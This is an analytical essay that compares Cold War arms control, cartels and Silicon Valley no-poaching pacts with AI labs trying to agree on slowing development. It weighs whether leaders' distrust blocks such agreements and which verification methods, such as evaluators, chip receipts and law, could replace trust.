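The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden ten tests among them and inspectors had chosen sites at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding at least one of ten hidden tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 42% |
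| 8 | 58% |
| 20 | 90% |

Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, so their actual chances would have been better. But the table suggests that the two sides had a substantive disagreement even at the end, when they were only two or three inspections apart.

Suspicion made the difference harder to close. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. He also believed he had already met the American terms. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records what a Soviet official named Zhukov told Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages to Moscow. Zhukov said Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him two or three inspections would be enough. When Kennedy refused that number, Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked".

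In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, the political scientist Deborah Larson (1997) defines a missed opportunity as a case where both sides would have preferred at least one available agreement to none. She argues that leaders often miss such opportunities because they misjudge an opponent's motives and dismiss sincere offers. By her definition, the full test ban was a missed opportunity only if Khrushchev would have accepted more than three inspections or Kennedy fewer than five, and neither man found out whether the other would.

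In the summer of 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev settled for a limited test ban. According to the oral-history organisation ADST (2016), negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, and their governments signed a treaty 21 days later. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory, but allowed underground tests. The Americans had suggested a limited ban three times since 1959. Both leaders also had reason to want a treaty that would isolate China, which was about to test its own bomb.

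### Osgood's small concessions

In a 1962 book, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start cooperating without trust. One side would announce a small concession, make it, and invite the other to reciprocate. If the other side did, the first could risk a larger concession. If not, the first should keep making small ones for some time. Osgood called this GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

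Kennedy did something similar in a speech on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". Five days later, he ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that both countries later cut military budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of nuclear material for weapons.

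Kennedy was probably not following Osgood. The Belfer Center's article says Kennedy knew the book, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech and that Bundy himself had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards. The speech also can't have brought Khrushchev to negotiate, because he had already accepted the Moscow talks that it announced, but it probably made the talks quicker and friendlier. The exchange of concessions slowed that autumn, partly because the Soviets had begun to make their own offers and Washington feared losing control of the process.

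### Nixon and Brezhnev

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

Their negotiators had been working since November 1969, but the two leaders had never held a summit before. Less than three weeks before they signed, Nixon had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, but Brezhnev still received him. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had developed a working relationship through private talks, but neither government relied on the other's word.

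Each country instead checked the other with satellites. Both agreements forbade interfering with the other side's satellites or deliberately hiding weapons from them, and the two governments set up a commission to discuss suspected violations. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied until 1989 that it broke the treaty.

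The need to verify compliance also shaped what the two sides agreed to limit. Satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries then added thousands of warheads. Leaders who distrust each other can evidently reach an agreement, but it may leave out whatever is hardest to verify.

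### Reagan and Gorbachev

Wheeler's strongest case for personal trust is the relationship between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. They first met in Geneva in November 1985, when Reagan's government believed the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 agreements. At Reykjavik in October 1986, they nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but failed because Reagan would not restrict his planned missile defences. In his memoirs, Reagan described the relationship as "something very close to a friendship".

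Gorbachev then made three concessions. In February 1987, he stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles also cover missile defence. In June, he accepted inspections of the places where both countries made and stored the missiles. In July, he offered to remove these missiles and shorter-range ones from Asia as well as Europe. He and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December. Their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors from each country monitored a missile plant in the other for 13 years.

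Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, argue that Gorbachev would not have accepted the inspections without first coming to trust Reagan. In their view, verification does not simply replace trust, because letting inspectors in makes a country vulnerable. They say a leader may doubt whether the other leader means well ("authenticity") or whether he can deliver what he promises ("capacity"). Gorbachev became fairly confident of Reagan's intentions but worried that Reagan was too weak at home to keep his promises.

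Reagan gave up little in return. According to Abraham Sofaer, a State Department lawyer at the time, the administration instead followed three rules. It would not try to overthrow the Soviet system, would keep negotiating on arms despite other disputes, and would not boast about Soviet concessions. Wheeler and his co-authors think this restraint was enough to reassure Gorbachev.

Sceptics give more credit to economics and power. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, for example, argued in 2000 that Soviet decline had made the rivalry too expensive to continue. Wheeler and colleagues reply that economic weakness mattered but did not determine Gorbachev's policy, and that his main competitors for the leadership in 1985 would probably have been more confrontational. This is a good reason to think it mattered who led the Soviet Union, but a weaker one to think it mattered how well he got on with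 Reagan.

The records from 1987 also show less trust than the memoirs do. Gorbachev later called a meeting that April with the US secretary of state, George Shultz, a "milestone". At the time, he complained to colleagues that Shultz was "too closely connected to the military-industrial complex", and described the American position as "very real extortion". He then made the second and third concessions anyway, so he was probably not acting mainly on trust, although he did think better of Reagan than of the hardliners around him.

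Kydd argues that Gorbachev's concessions, which also included leaving Afghanistan and letting Eastern European governments fall, reassured the West because a hostile Soviet leader would not have made them. This explanation does not require friendship, since such concessions can persuade people who have never met the leader making them. It is better at explaining why the West came to trust Gorbachev than why he took the first risks.

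The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty stayed in force after Reagan and Gorbachev left office. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### What face-to-face bonds can do

Holmes and Wheeler list four conditions for a bond between leaders: the leaders must meet in person, exclude outsiders from the conversation, concentrate on the same thing and come to share a mood. In diplomacy, concentrating on the same thing means that each leader recognises that the other acts partly out of fear, and that his own side has helped cause that fear. Wheeler thinks a strong enough bond can make each leader stop calculating the risk that the other will betray him.

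Other scholars doubt that such bonds explain many agreements. Discussing Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies* in *Roundtable XI-4*, Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) note that only one of the book's three main cases produced both a bond and an agreement. Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, came to trust each other in the late 1990s, but Pakistan's army chief ruined their peace process by attacking India at Kargil.

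Janice Stein adds two cases. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely, yet their countries made a lasting peace. Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977 had convinced most senior Israelis that he was serious. Wheeler answers that it did not convince Begin and that the treaty required American mediation. In Stein's other case, Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un of North Korea praised each other warmly after meeting in Singapore in 2018, but their second summit, in Hanoi in 2019, failed because they still disagreed about substance. Wheeler thinks one or both may have been faking the friendship.

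Even if friendly summits were clearly linked to agreements, it would be hard to tell whether the summits caused the agreements, because leaders are more likely to meet when a deal is already within reach. Holmes and Wheeler acknowledge this problem.

### Scientists across the divide

Scientists from the two sides often understood each other sooner than their leaders did. In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. But the experts had not settled who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary, and the diplomats argued about both for years.

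Scientists also met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. At a 1962 conference, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors that would need no foreign staff. Khrushchev included three such stations in his offer that December. But informal contact could also mislead, as in the argument over what Wiesner had promised.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives scientists some of the credit for the 1972 treaty on missile defence. In 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected limits on defences. American scientists spent years explaining to Soviet colleagues that defences would lead each side to build more missiles. In 1986, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, helped a private American group set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site. Soviet officials therefore had some experience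 of foreign monitors before they accepted inspections of missile plants.

Researchers at rival AI labs have had similar exchanges, such as the cross-tests of 2025 and the loss figures that Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan published in 2026. These researchers have an advantage over the physicists because many of them have worked together. But they may own shares in the companies whose claims they judge.

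### How well the comparison fits AI labs

Amodei has himself compared limits on AI with limits on missiles. The comparison works better for some parts of the problem than for others.

Arms control mostly involved two governments, but an agreement among five American labs would involve ten pairs of leaders. A reconciliation between Altman and Amodei would leave the other nine pairs unchanged, so a personal bond could help less than it did in arms control. A single feud could do more damage, but only if the agreement requires every lab to join. France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty, and it still held among the countries that signed because neither was close to overtaking them. The other labs would find it much harder to ignore a lab close to the lead that refused to pause.

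Investors also make personal trust matter less, because they add to the problem Wheeler calls capacity, which is whether a leader can deliver what he promises. OpenAI's leaders might trust Amodei and still be unsure what Anthropic's shareholders would accept. Presidents faced similar limits. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the 1963 treaty, and the military chiefs supported it only on conditions. Musk is less constrained than Kennedy was, because he holds a large majority of the votes at SpaceX.

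Kennedy died within four months of the test ban, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the next year, but the treaty survived because it bound governments. A contract could bind a company in the same way, whereas a personal understanding between Altman and Hassabis would have lost much of its value when Hassabis stepped down. AI researchers also change employers, which Soviet missile designers could not easily do. A lab that secretly broke a pause would risk someone who knew about it joining a competitor, so rivals would depend a little less on its leader's honesty.

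Competition law hinders almost everything the literature recommends. Kissinger and Dobrynin could talk alone for hours, but lawyers would worry about two chief executives doing the same. Even Osgood's method, in which each side acts separately, could raise legal concerns because he wanted each concession to come with an open invitation to respond. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, an advertising company, for using a call with investors to invite a competitor to end a price war. A lab that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do might face a similar complaint. These legal limits make trust harder to build. They also make it more important, because leaders who can't safely write down what they expect of each other have to rely more on guesses about character.

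The labs have also applied Osgood's advice unevenly. Anthropic followed it by announcing its embedded evaluators before they started work, but OpenAI disclosed its September pause too late to affect what its rivals did that autumn.

Unlike the Cold War superpowers, AI labs are subject to a government. Congress could require every lab to accept the same inspectors and could punish any lab that cheated, so the leaders would need to trust each other much less. Labs can also use neutral evaluators such as METR. Khrushchev feared that foreign inspectors would see how weak he was. A lab has the same reason to keep out a competitor's staff, but less reason to refuse evaluators who work for none of the labs.

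Without inspectors, trust matters more for AI labs than it did for Nixon and Brezhnev, because satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model. A superpower that was cheated also had time to respond, since missiles took years to build and it already had thousands of its own, while a lab might have only months and no comparable reserve.

The AI lab leaders' shared past probably matters most for the kind of trust Wheeler describes. Reagan and Gorbachev began as strangers who knew each other mainly as representatives of hostile systems, so a few good conversations could change their minds. Amodei's low opinion of Altman rests on particular incidents from their years as colleagues, which a friendly meeting would not explain away. The kind of restraint Sofaer described would be easier to achieve, because the companies could agree to stop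 mocking each other's concessions without their leaders having to forgive each other.

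## Trust between executives in cartels and no-poaching pacts

Rival executives have also made agreements that no government negotiated or enforced. In a cartel, competitors agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Most countries ban this, so members can't sue a partner that cheats and have to rely on trust, threats or their own monitoring. Cartels therefore show what business rivals can agree on when they have good reason to doubt one another.

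### How long cartels last and why they end

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. The cartels had lasted 8.1 years on average, and half had lasted at least seven. Economists had long expected cartels to collapse quickly, because each member can profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price.

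| How the cartel ended | Cartels | Share | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities stepped in, often after a tip or complaint | 49 | 60% | 7.8 |
| A member reported it in return for amnesty | 17 | 21% | 10.3 |
| Outside producers took too much of the market | 7 | 9% | 6.4 |
| Members cheated | 6 | 7% | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 2% | 4.5 |

Cheating ended few of these cartels, though many tolerated a little of it for years. Reporting one's partners to prosecutors is also a betrayal, and cheating and reporting together ended 28 per cent of the cartels. Money seems to explain some of these reports better than broken friendships do. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to a cartel that no longer had much effect on the price of methionine, an animal-feed additive. It did not report a more successful cartel in another chemical, where it and one partner controlled the whole market.

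The table has no row for disagreement. The best source on that is an earlier survey, Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), which includes case studies of 19 industries with 50 cartel episodes. New competitors ended just over a third of the episodes, failed bargaining about a quarter, legal action a little over 10 per cent, and cheating less than 10 per cent. Older international samples combine cheating and disagreement, with totals that range from 24 to 59 per cent. Where the two can be separated, members fell out over their shares more often than over secret violations. AI labs might likewise find it harder to agree on how much each should slow down than to believe one another's promises.

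In the 2010 study, a third of the cartels had agreed in advance how a member that sold too much would compensate the others, and these were significantly less likely to break up on their own. About a fifth had retaliated against members for cheating, and these were more likely to break up. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," Levenstein and Suslow wrote, though retaliation may be more a symptom of trouble than a cause of it. Cartels were also more likely to break up when one member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts, presumably because a company in that position can't wait for future profits.

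In theory, a cartel should be harder to sustain when it has more members. Suppose *n* identical companies share a monopoly profit equally, and a cheater can take all of it for one year, after which nobody earns anything. A company will keep to the agreement only if it values a dollar next year at 1 − 1/*n* dollars or more today. That is 50 cents with two companies and 80 cents with five. Yet Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members had no effect on how likely a cartel was to break up, and they say every comparable study has found the same. This is some evidence against the idea that founding more AI labs made agreements much harder. But the finding covers only cartels that got started, and a large group may fail to reach an agreement at all.

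### The lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that makes chickens and pigs grow faster. Three Japanese and Korean companies made all of it until about 1990, and at times they fixed the price as high as $3 a pound. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American food processor, built the world's largest lysine plant, another Korean company entered the market, and the price fell to about 70 cents. The FBI taped much of what the companies did next, so it is unusually well documented. Judge Kanne (2000) recounts the events in his appeals court opinion, *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*.

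In June 1992, executives from ADM and two of the Japanese companies, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko, met in Mexico City. They easily agreed to raise prices but did not agree on how much each company could sell. ADM wanted a third of the market. Ajinomoto, the industry leader, doubted that ADM could make that much, so that September ADM let Ajinomoto officials and an engineer inspect its plant.

The companies had many reasons to distrust each other. Kanne writes that executives at ADM and its Asian partners "spied on each other" and hired prostitutes to get information from competitors. That summer Mark Whitacre, an ADM executive who was embezzling from the company, falsely claimed that Ajinomoto had placed a saboteur in the plant and that an Ajinomoto engineer wanted $10 million for the saboteur's name. Dwayne Andreas, the head of ADM, believed him and called the CIA. ADM's executives still met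 Ajinomoto's in Paris that October. The call also brought in the FBI, and Whitacre confessed to the lie and spent the next two and a half years secretly recording his fellow conspirators.

The first agreement covered only prices, and by the spring of 1993 the companies were undercutting one another. In October, Andreas's son Michael told Kazutoshi Yamada of Ajinomoto that ADM would flood the market unless the companies agreed on quotas. ADM then accepted less than a third of the market in return for a large part of the market's future growth.

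In Mexico City, ADM's Terrance Wilson had suggested that each company choose an auditor to receive its sales figures. The cartel settled on a simpler system in which each producer telephoned its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto, a manager at Ajinomoto. According to *Caught in the Act*, by the Justice Department official Hammond (2005), the "auditor" in many cartels is one of the conspirators, who adds up the reports on a score sheet that compares each company's sales with its quota.

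Any company that finished the year over its quota had to buy an amount equal to its excess from companies that had sold too little. Suppose a company sold 1,000 tonnes over its quota by charging $1.10 a pound instead of the agreed $1.20. It would then have to buy 1,000 tonnes from its partners at $1.20, losing about $220,000 on the extra sales. Mimoto testified that "lowering the price is very silly" under such an arrangement. In 1994 every company finished fairly close to its quota.

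A company could still have lied to Mimoto about its sales. Other cartels checked sales more carefully, as Levenstein and Suslow describe. The Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche used Japan's export statistics to check on its partner Takeda, the only cartel member making vitamin B2 there. Makers of insulated pipes had their accountants certify their sales.

FBI raids ended the lysine cartel in 1995. ADM paid a $100 million fine, then a record, and a jury convicted Whitacre, Wilson and Michael Andreas. The cartel had worked for more than a year even though its members lied to and spied on one another, which is good evidence that rivals can replace much of the trust they lack with rules. But the rules only covered sales and did not help members detect an informant.

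AI labs could copy the compensation rule. A lab that used more computing power than an agreement allowed might have to give the others an equal amount. Labs would then gain less by cheating, so they would need less trust in one another. The rule would work less well if the cheater had already used the extra computing power to gain a lead that the others couldn't close with the compensation.

### The Gary dinners

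American steelmakers had earlier tried to rely on personal acquaintance. Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, invited the heads of competing companies to dinner in New York in November 1907, when a financial panic threatened to start a price war. He held more dinners over the next three years. The guests told one another their current and planned prices, but signed no contract and set no quotas. Gary said their respect and affection for one another bound them more tightly than a contract would.

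Prices held for more than a year, although demand had collapsed. But smaller companies began to undercut the others, and in February 1909 U.S. Steel gave up and cut its own prices. The dinners later resumed, then ended in 1911, several months before the government sued to break up U.S. Steel. U.S. Steel won in the Supreme Court in 1920. The majority wrote that the company's attempts to work with competitors had met with "instances of success and failure".

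Friendship may not fully explain the successes. U.S. Steel made about half of the country's steel and could have ruined many of Gary's guests in a price war, which gave them a reason to cooperate. No AI lab has that kind of power over the others.

### Steve Jobs, Eric Schmidt and the no-poaching pacts

The labs now bid openly for one another's researchers, but in the 2000s several Silicon Valley companies secretly agreed not to. Most of these pacts were between two companies and banned "cold calling", which means approaching a competitor's employees who haven't applied for a job. Apple had pacts with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google had others with Intel and Intuit.

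Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, personally made and enforced Apple's side of the pacts. In February 2005, when Google was trying to recruit from Apple's web browser team, Jobs phoned Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Brin told colleagues that Jobs had threatened "war" if Google hired any of the team's members. Within days, Apple also told its own recruiters not to pursue Google's staff. Bill Campbell, who sat on Apple's board and advised Google's leaders, helped maintain good relations between the companies.

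Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, joined Apple's board in 2006. The following March, Steve Jobs emailed him to complain that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Schmidt told his staff to stop the recruiting, and Google decided to dismiss the recruiter within the hour. When Jobs heard, he replied with a smiley face.

The pact needed no auditor, because an employee who received a recruiting call could tell Apple. Jobs could then contact Schmidt directly, and Schmidt could correct the breach, which he might not have ordered, before Apple retaliated. Similar contact between lab leaders would be useful if, for example, one lab's engineers accidentally broke an agreed limit on training.

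Jobs also relied on threats. In 2007 he proposed a pact to Ed Colligan, the head of the phone maker Palm, and hinted at a patent fight if Colligan refused. Colligan refused, telling him the idea was wrong and probably illegal. So knowing Jobs personally was not enough to make someone agree. Jobs and Schmidt later fell out over Android, Google's phone software, and Schmidt left Apple's board in August 2009. The Justice Department was already investigating the pacts by then, so nobody can tell whether Apple and Google would have kept their pact after the quarrel.

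In September 2010, the US Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar and settled with them on the same day. The companies paid no fine but promised not to make no-poaching agreements for five years. Employees also brought a class action, which Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled for $415 million. A judge approved that settlement in 2015, after rejecting an earlier offer of $324.5 million as too low. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm had already settled for $20 million. With about 64,000 employees in the class, the total came to roughly $6,800 each before legal fees.

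The pacts seem to have lowered pay. In *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (2021), the economist Matthew Gibson compared salaries at the colluding companies with those at other companies, before and after the investigation. He estimated that the pacts had reduced pay at the colluding companies by 5.6 per cent.

### Social ties and collusion

*Collusion Through Common Leadership* (Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager, 2025) uses the same court records to test more directly whether connections between leaders matter. It identifies which pairs of companies had no-poaching pacts and when each pair began to share an executive or director. Among pairs with no shared leader, 1.2 per cent colluded. The probability of collusion rose by 12 percentage points after a pair began to share a leader, and how closely the companies competed did not explain the increase.

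This is a large effect, but a shared director can help two companies exchange information as well as trust each other. Companies that already wanted to collude may also have chosen to share a director. American law generally bars a person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, so AI labs couldn't easily copy the arrangement.

Friendship may help too. In *Friendships among Competitors in the Sydney Hotel Industry* (2000), Paul Ingram and Peter Roberts asked the managers of about 40 hotels which competitors were their friends. Hotels whose managers had more such friends earned more per available room, especially when those friends were also friends with one another. Ingram and Roberts did not show that the managers fixed prices. Friends might have sent each other guests when their own hotels were full, and successful managers might find it easier to make friends.

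Shared background can affect whom a cartel lets in. Levenstein and Suslow describe a 1999 study by Joel Podolny and Fiona Scott Morton, which found that British shipping cartels were more likely to accept new competitors whose owners had high social status and more likely to start price wars against the others. Members may have expected people like themselves to keep an agreement, or they may just have looked down on owners of lower status.

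In a laboratory experiment reported in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues found that high fines strongly discouraged people from forming a cartel when the first participant to report it escaped punishment, even if there was no chance that the authorities would discover it on their own. The main deterrent was the fear that a partner would report them. This is good evidence that distrust can prevent an agreement when betrayal would do serious harm, as it would to a lab that paused while a rival secretly kept training.

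### Why AI labs differ from cartels

A cartel makes money for its members almost immediately, whereas a limit on the pace of AI development would probably cost the labs money at first. The main benefit of a safety agreement is a lower risk of disaster, which is hard to see and benefits the whole world. Executives who put up with people they distrusted to charge more for lysine might not have put up with them for a deal that cost them money.

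Cartel members can also usually survive a betrayal. When the first lysine agreement failed, the companies lost some profit and negotiated again. A lab that fell a year behind a cheating rival might never get the chance to negotiate again.

The surviving evidence is biased because it comes mostly from cartels that prosecutors caught. Cartels that collapsed quickly often escaped notice, so the average life of all cartels is probably shorter than eight years. If distrust kept two executives from ever making a deal, there would be nothing to prosecute, so the samples miss the cases that matter most here. Prosecutors also need proof. Levenstein and Suslow found that authorities were about two and a half times as likely to break up a cartel in a given year if a trade association helped to run it, probably because the association left records. Score sheets also provide written evidence, but an understanding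 between old friends may leave none. Studies of convicted cartels may therefore exaggerate how much successful collusion depends on formal checks rather than personal trust.

Cartels had to hide their agreements, which made it risky to use outside auditors. If the law allowed labs to make a safety agreement, they could hire inspectors openly and sue a member that broke its word. Until the law is clear, labs that try to coordinate will have some of the same reasons for secrecy as Schmidt, who once asked a colleague to pass on Google's no-call policy verbally to avoid a paper trail.

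## Whether distrust blocks agreements: the arguments

Cartel members who lied to one another could still keep an agreement if they could count each other's sales. AI labs have nothing so easy to count, and people disagree about how much this makes their leaders' distrust matter. Splitting each view into separate premises makes it easier to test, because some premises are much weaker than others.

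### Distrust as an obstacle

The argument that distrust blocks agreements runs as follows.

1. A limit on the pace of AI development will hold only if each lab can rely on its rivals' word.
2. These leaders doubt one another's word in particular, more than they would doubt a stranger's.
3. Nothing available can replace a rival's word.
4. Distrust therefore prevents the leaders from agreeing on a limit.

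Journalists usually make the argument more loosely. VandeHei writes that the motives of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis help explain their "business strategies, public posturing and conflicts", but he doesn't claim that those motives decide what they will sign. Berkowitz describes the labs setting their feuds aside in September, which counts against the argument that distrust blocks agreements, but only for statements of support.

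Economic models disagree about whether a limit depends on labs trusting one another's promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a future race can keep two selfish firms at a slower pace today, provided each can see soon enough when the other speeds up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail even among labs that trusted one another, because each would gain by speeding up while the rest kept the pledge. Gan's model is probably too pessimistic, because its labs choose their speed once and can't react if another lab cheats. Trust matters most when labs want a limit but can't see one another's unreleased models, which may well be their situation now.

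There is good evidence that Amodei doubts Altman's honesty and that Altman and Musk doubt each other's. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Hassabis. The four labs whose leaders endorsed a slowdown form six pairs, so the premise that leaders distrust particular rivals is well supported for only two pairs. But both pairs include OpenAI, and a limit that left out OpenAI would be of little use to the other labs.

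VandeHei also describes Amodei as believing he must get there before "the reckless" do, and finds it unclear whether "the reckless" are China or Altman. If Amodei means Altman, he distrusts Altman's aims as well as his honesty, and a pause would only postpone what Amodei fears, even if OpenAI kept to it.

Even strong personal distrust blocks an agreement only if the leaders would otherwise have trusted each other enough to make one. Suppose Amodei thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Altman would keep to a limit, and a 60 per cent chance that a stranger would. The assurance game required 67 per cent without verification, so he should refuse an agreement with either. With early detection of cheating it required 33 per cent, so he should accept an agreement with either. His history with Altman would change his decision only if the threshold lay between 40 and 60 per cent.

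### Substitutes for a rival's word

The weakest premise is that nothing can replace a rival's word. Several things can replace part of it, although none is complete today.

Outside evaluators are the furthest along. METR already works inside Anthropic, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to the same arrangement, which gives evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. They can check whether a lab follows its own safety rules. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that at most labs an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but can't stop anything. Rivals would also have to trust that the lab had shown its evaluators the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate verification problem.

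Technical checks on computing power could eventually reveal a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that a party used its declared chips as it says and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. The study describes six methods, which are security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A party that wanted to cheat could probably get around the chip features, traffic readers and sensors until engineers have done much more work on them.

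Baker and colleagues intended their methods for governments, and the methods cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months. American labs have no intelligence agencies, but their employees change jobs often and can testify in the same courts, so whistleblowing might work better for labs than for states.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for the work they do. An inspector could add up the receipts to confirm that a lab had not done a training run above a set size. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, which can do 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and its receipts cover 70 million. The missing 2 million could be unreported work by about 2,800 chips running all month, though repairs and idle time might also explain the gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to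 record all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that a lab can't later change its account of what the chips did. The method doesn't address chips that the lab never declared.

Counting chips is not enough, because better research methods can produce a more capable model from the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. Inspectors could therefore monitor both the computing power and the researchers. The paper also predicts that AI will take over research tasks, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to interview.

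Replacing trust almost entirely would require very intrusive rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty for governments that don't trust each other. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Five companies couldn't impose such a rule on everyone else. Gan writes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that even with good monitoring, each country would have an incentive to advance secretly.

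Contracts can penalize a lab that is caught cheating, but they don't help anyone catch it. The penalties would also have to be enormous. If a secret lead was worth $100 billion, the chance of discovery was 50 per cent, and the cheater kept the lead even when caught, only a penalty above $200 billion would deter a lab that cared only about money. American courts generally won't enforce a sum meant to punish rather than compensate, and they might refuse to enforce a limit on pace at all without an antitrust waiver. Courts are also slow, and Musk's dispute with OpenAI took more than two years to go from his first lawsuit to a verdict. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a more useful contract that would give an outsider the power to stop a lab. A lab that feared cheating would gain more from an evaluator who could halt a rival's training run than from damages years later.

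Go-betweens can help labs find out whether a deal is possible, though they can't verify compliance either. A neutral person could ask each lab privately how long a delay it would accept, and announce a figure only if the answers overlapped, so no lab would have to reveal its position first. Every lab would have to trust the go-between, and Shivon Zilis's messages to Musk about OpenAI show that this is not always wise. A go-between can also create legal trouble. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that Apple had broken antitrust law by organising an agreement among book publishers to raise the price of e-books.

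Law could do the most, because a government can compel inspections and punish a lab that never agreed to anything. Existing American laws do little of this. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX for 14 minutes of computing. The White House accord has no penalties, and Gan points out in a paper on prizes that turning its audits into law would still leave each lab free to choose its speed. If a law limited speed, labs would have to trust the government to apply it fairly, and Anthropic has had some reason to doubt that since its quarrel with the Pentagon.

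As of December 2026, no combination of these substitutes could reliably expose a secret effort to improve a model. The argument therefore describes the present fairly well, but it doesn't show that the leaders must reconcile before they can agree, because better verification would also help.

### Incentives as the obstacle

The opposing argument is that distrust affects only how the leaders talk.

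1. Each lab gains by racing, whatever its leader thinks of the other leaders.
2. Strangers in the same jobs would therefore race too.
3. Leaders on good terms have agreed on no more than leaders on bad terms.
4. The quarrels therefore affect what the leaders say but not what they agree.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for a similar view. "This is not a story about the people," they write, blaming the way companies, capital and countries interact. They cite an estimate by The Information that in eleven months Anthropic had made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion. Commitments of that size would push any chief executive to keep the company growing.

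Gan's paper on prizes quantifies the incentive in a scenario where AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but bears only part of the extra risk that its speed creates. Three racing labs take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 per cent. Even without a common rule, the labs would take 55 months and run a 12 per cent risk if speed no longer helped a lab win the prize.

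The model produces a dangerous race without any feud, which shows that enmity isn't necessary for one, though it may still contribute to the real race. Gan assumes that labs put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to whatever value produces that result. A chief executive's wish to beat a particular rival would also make a lab race harder, and this method would count that wish as desire for the prize. The 75 per cent figure is also an input, taken from another group's scenario. When Gan lowers it to 25 per cent, the prize explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule.

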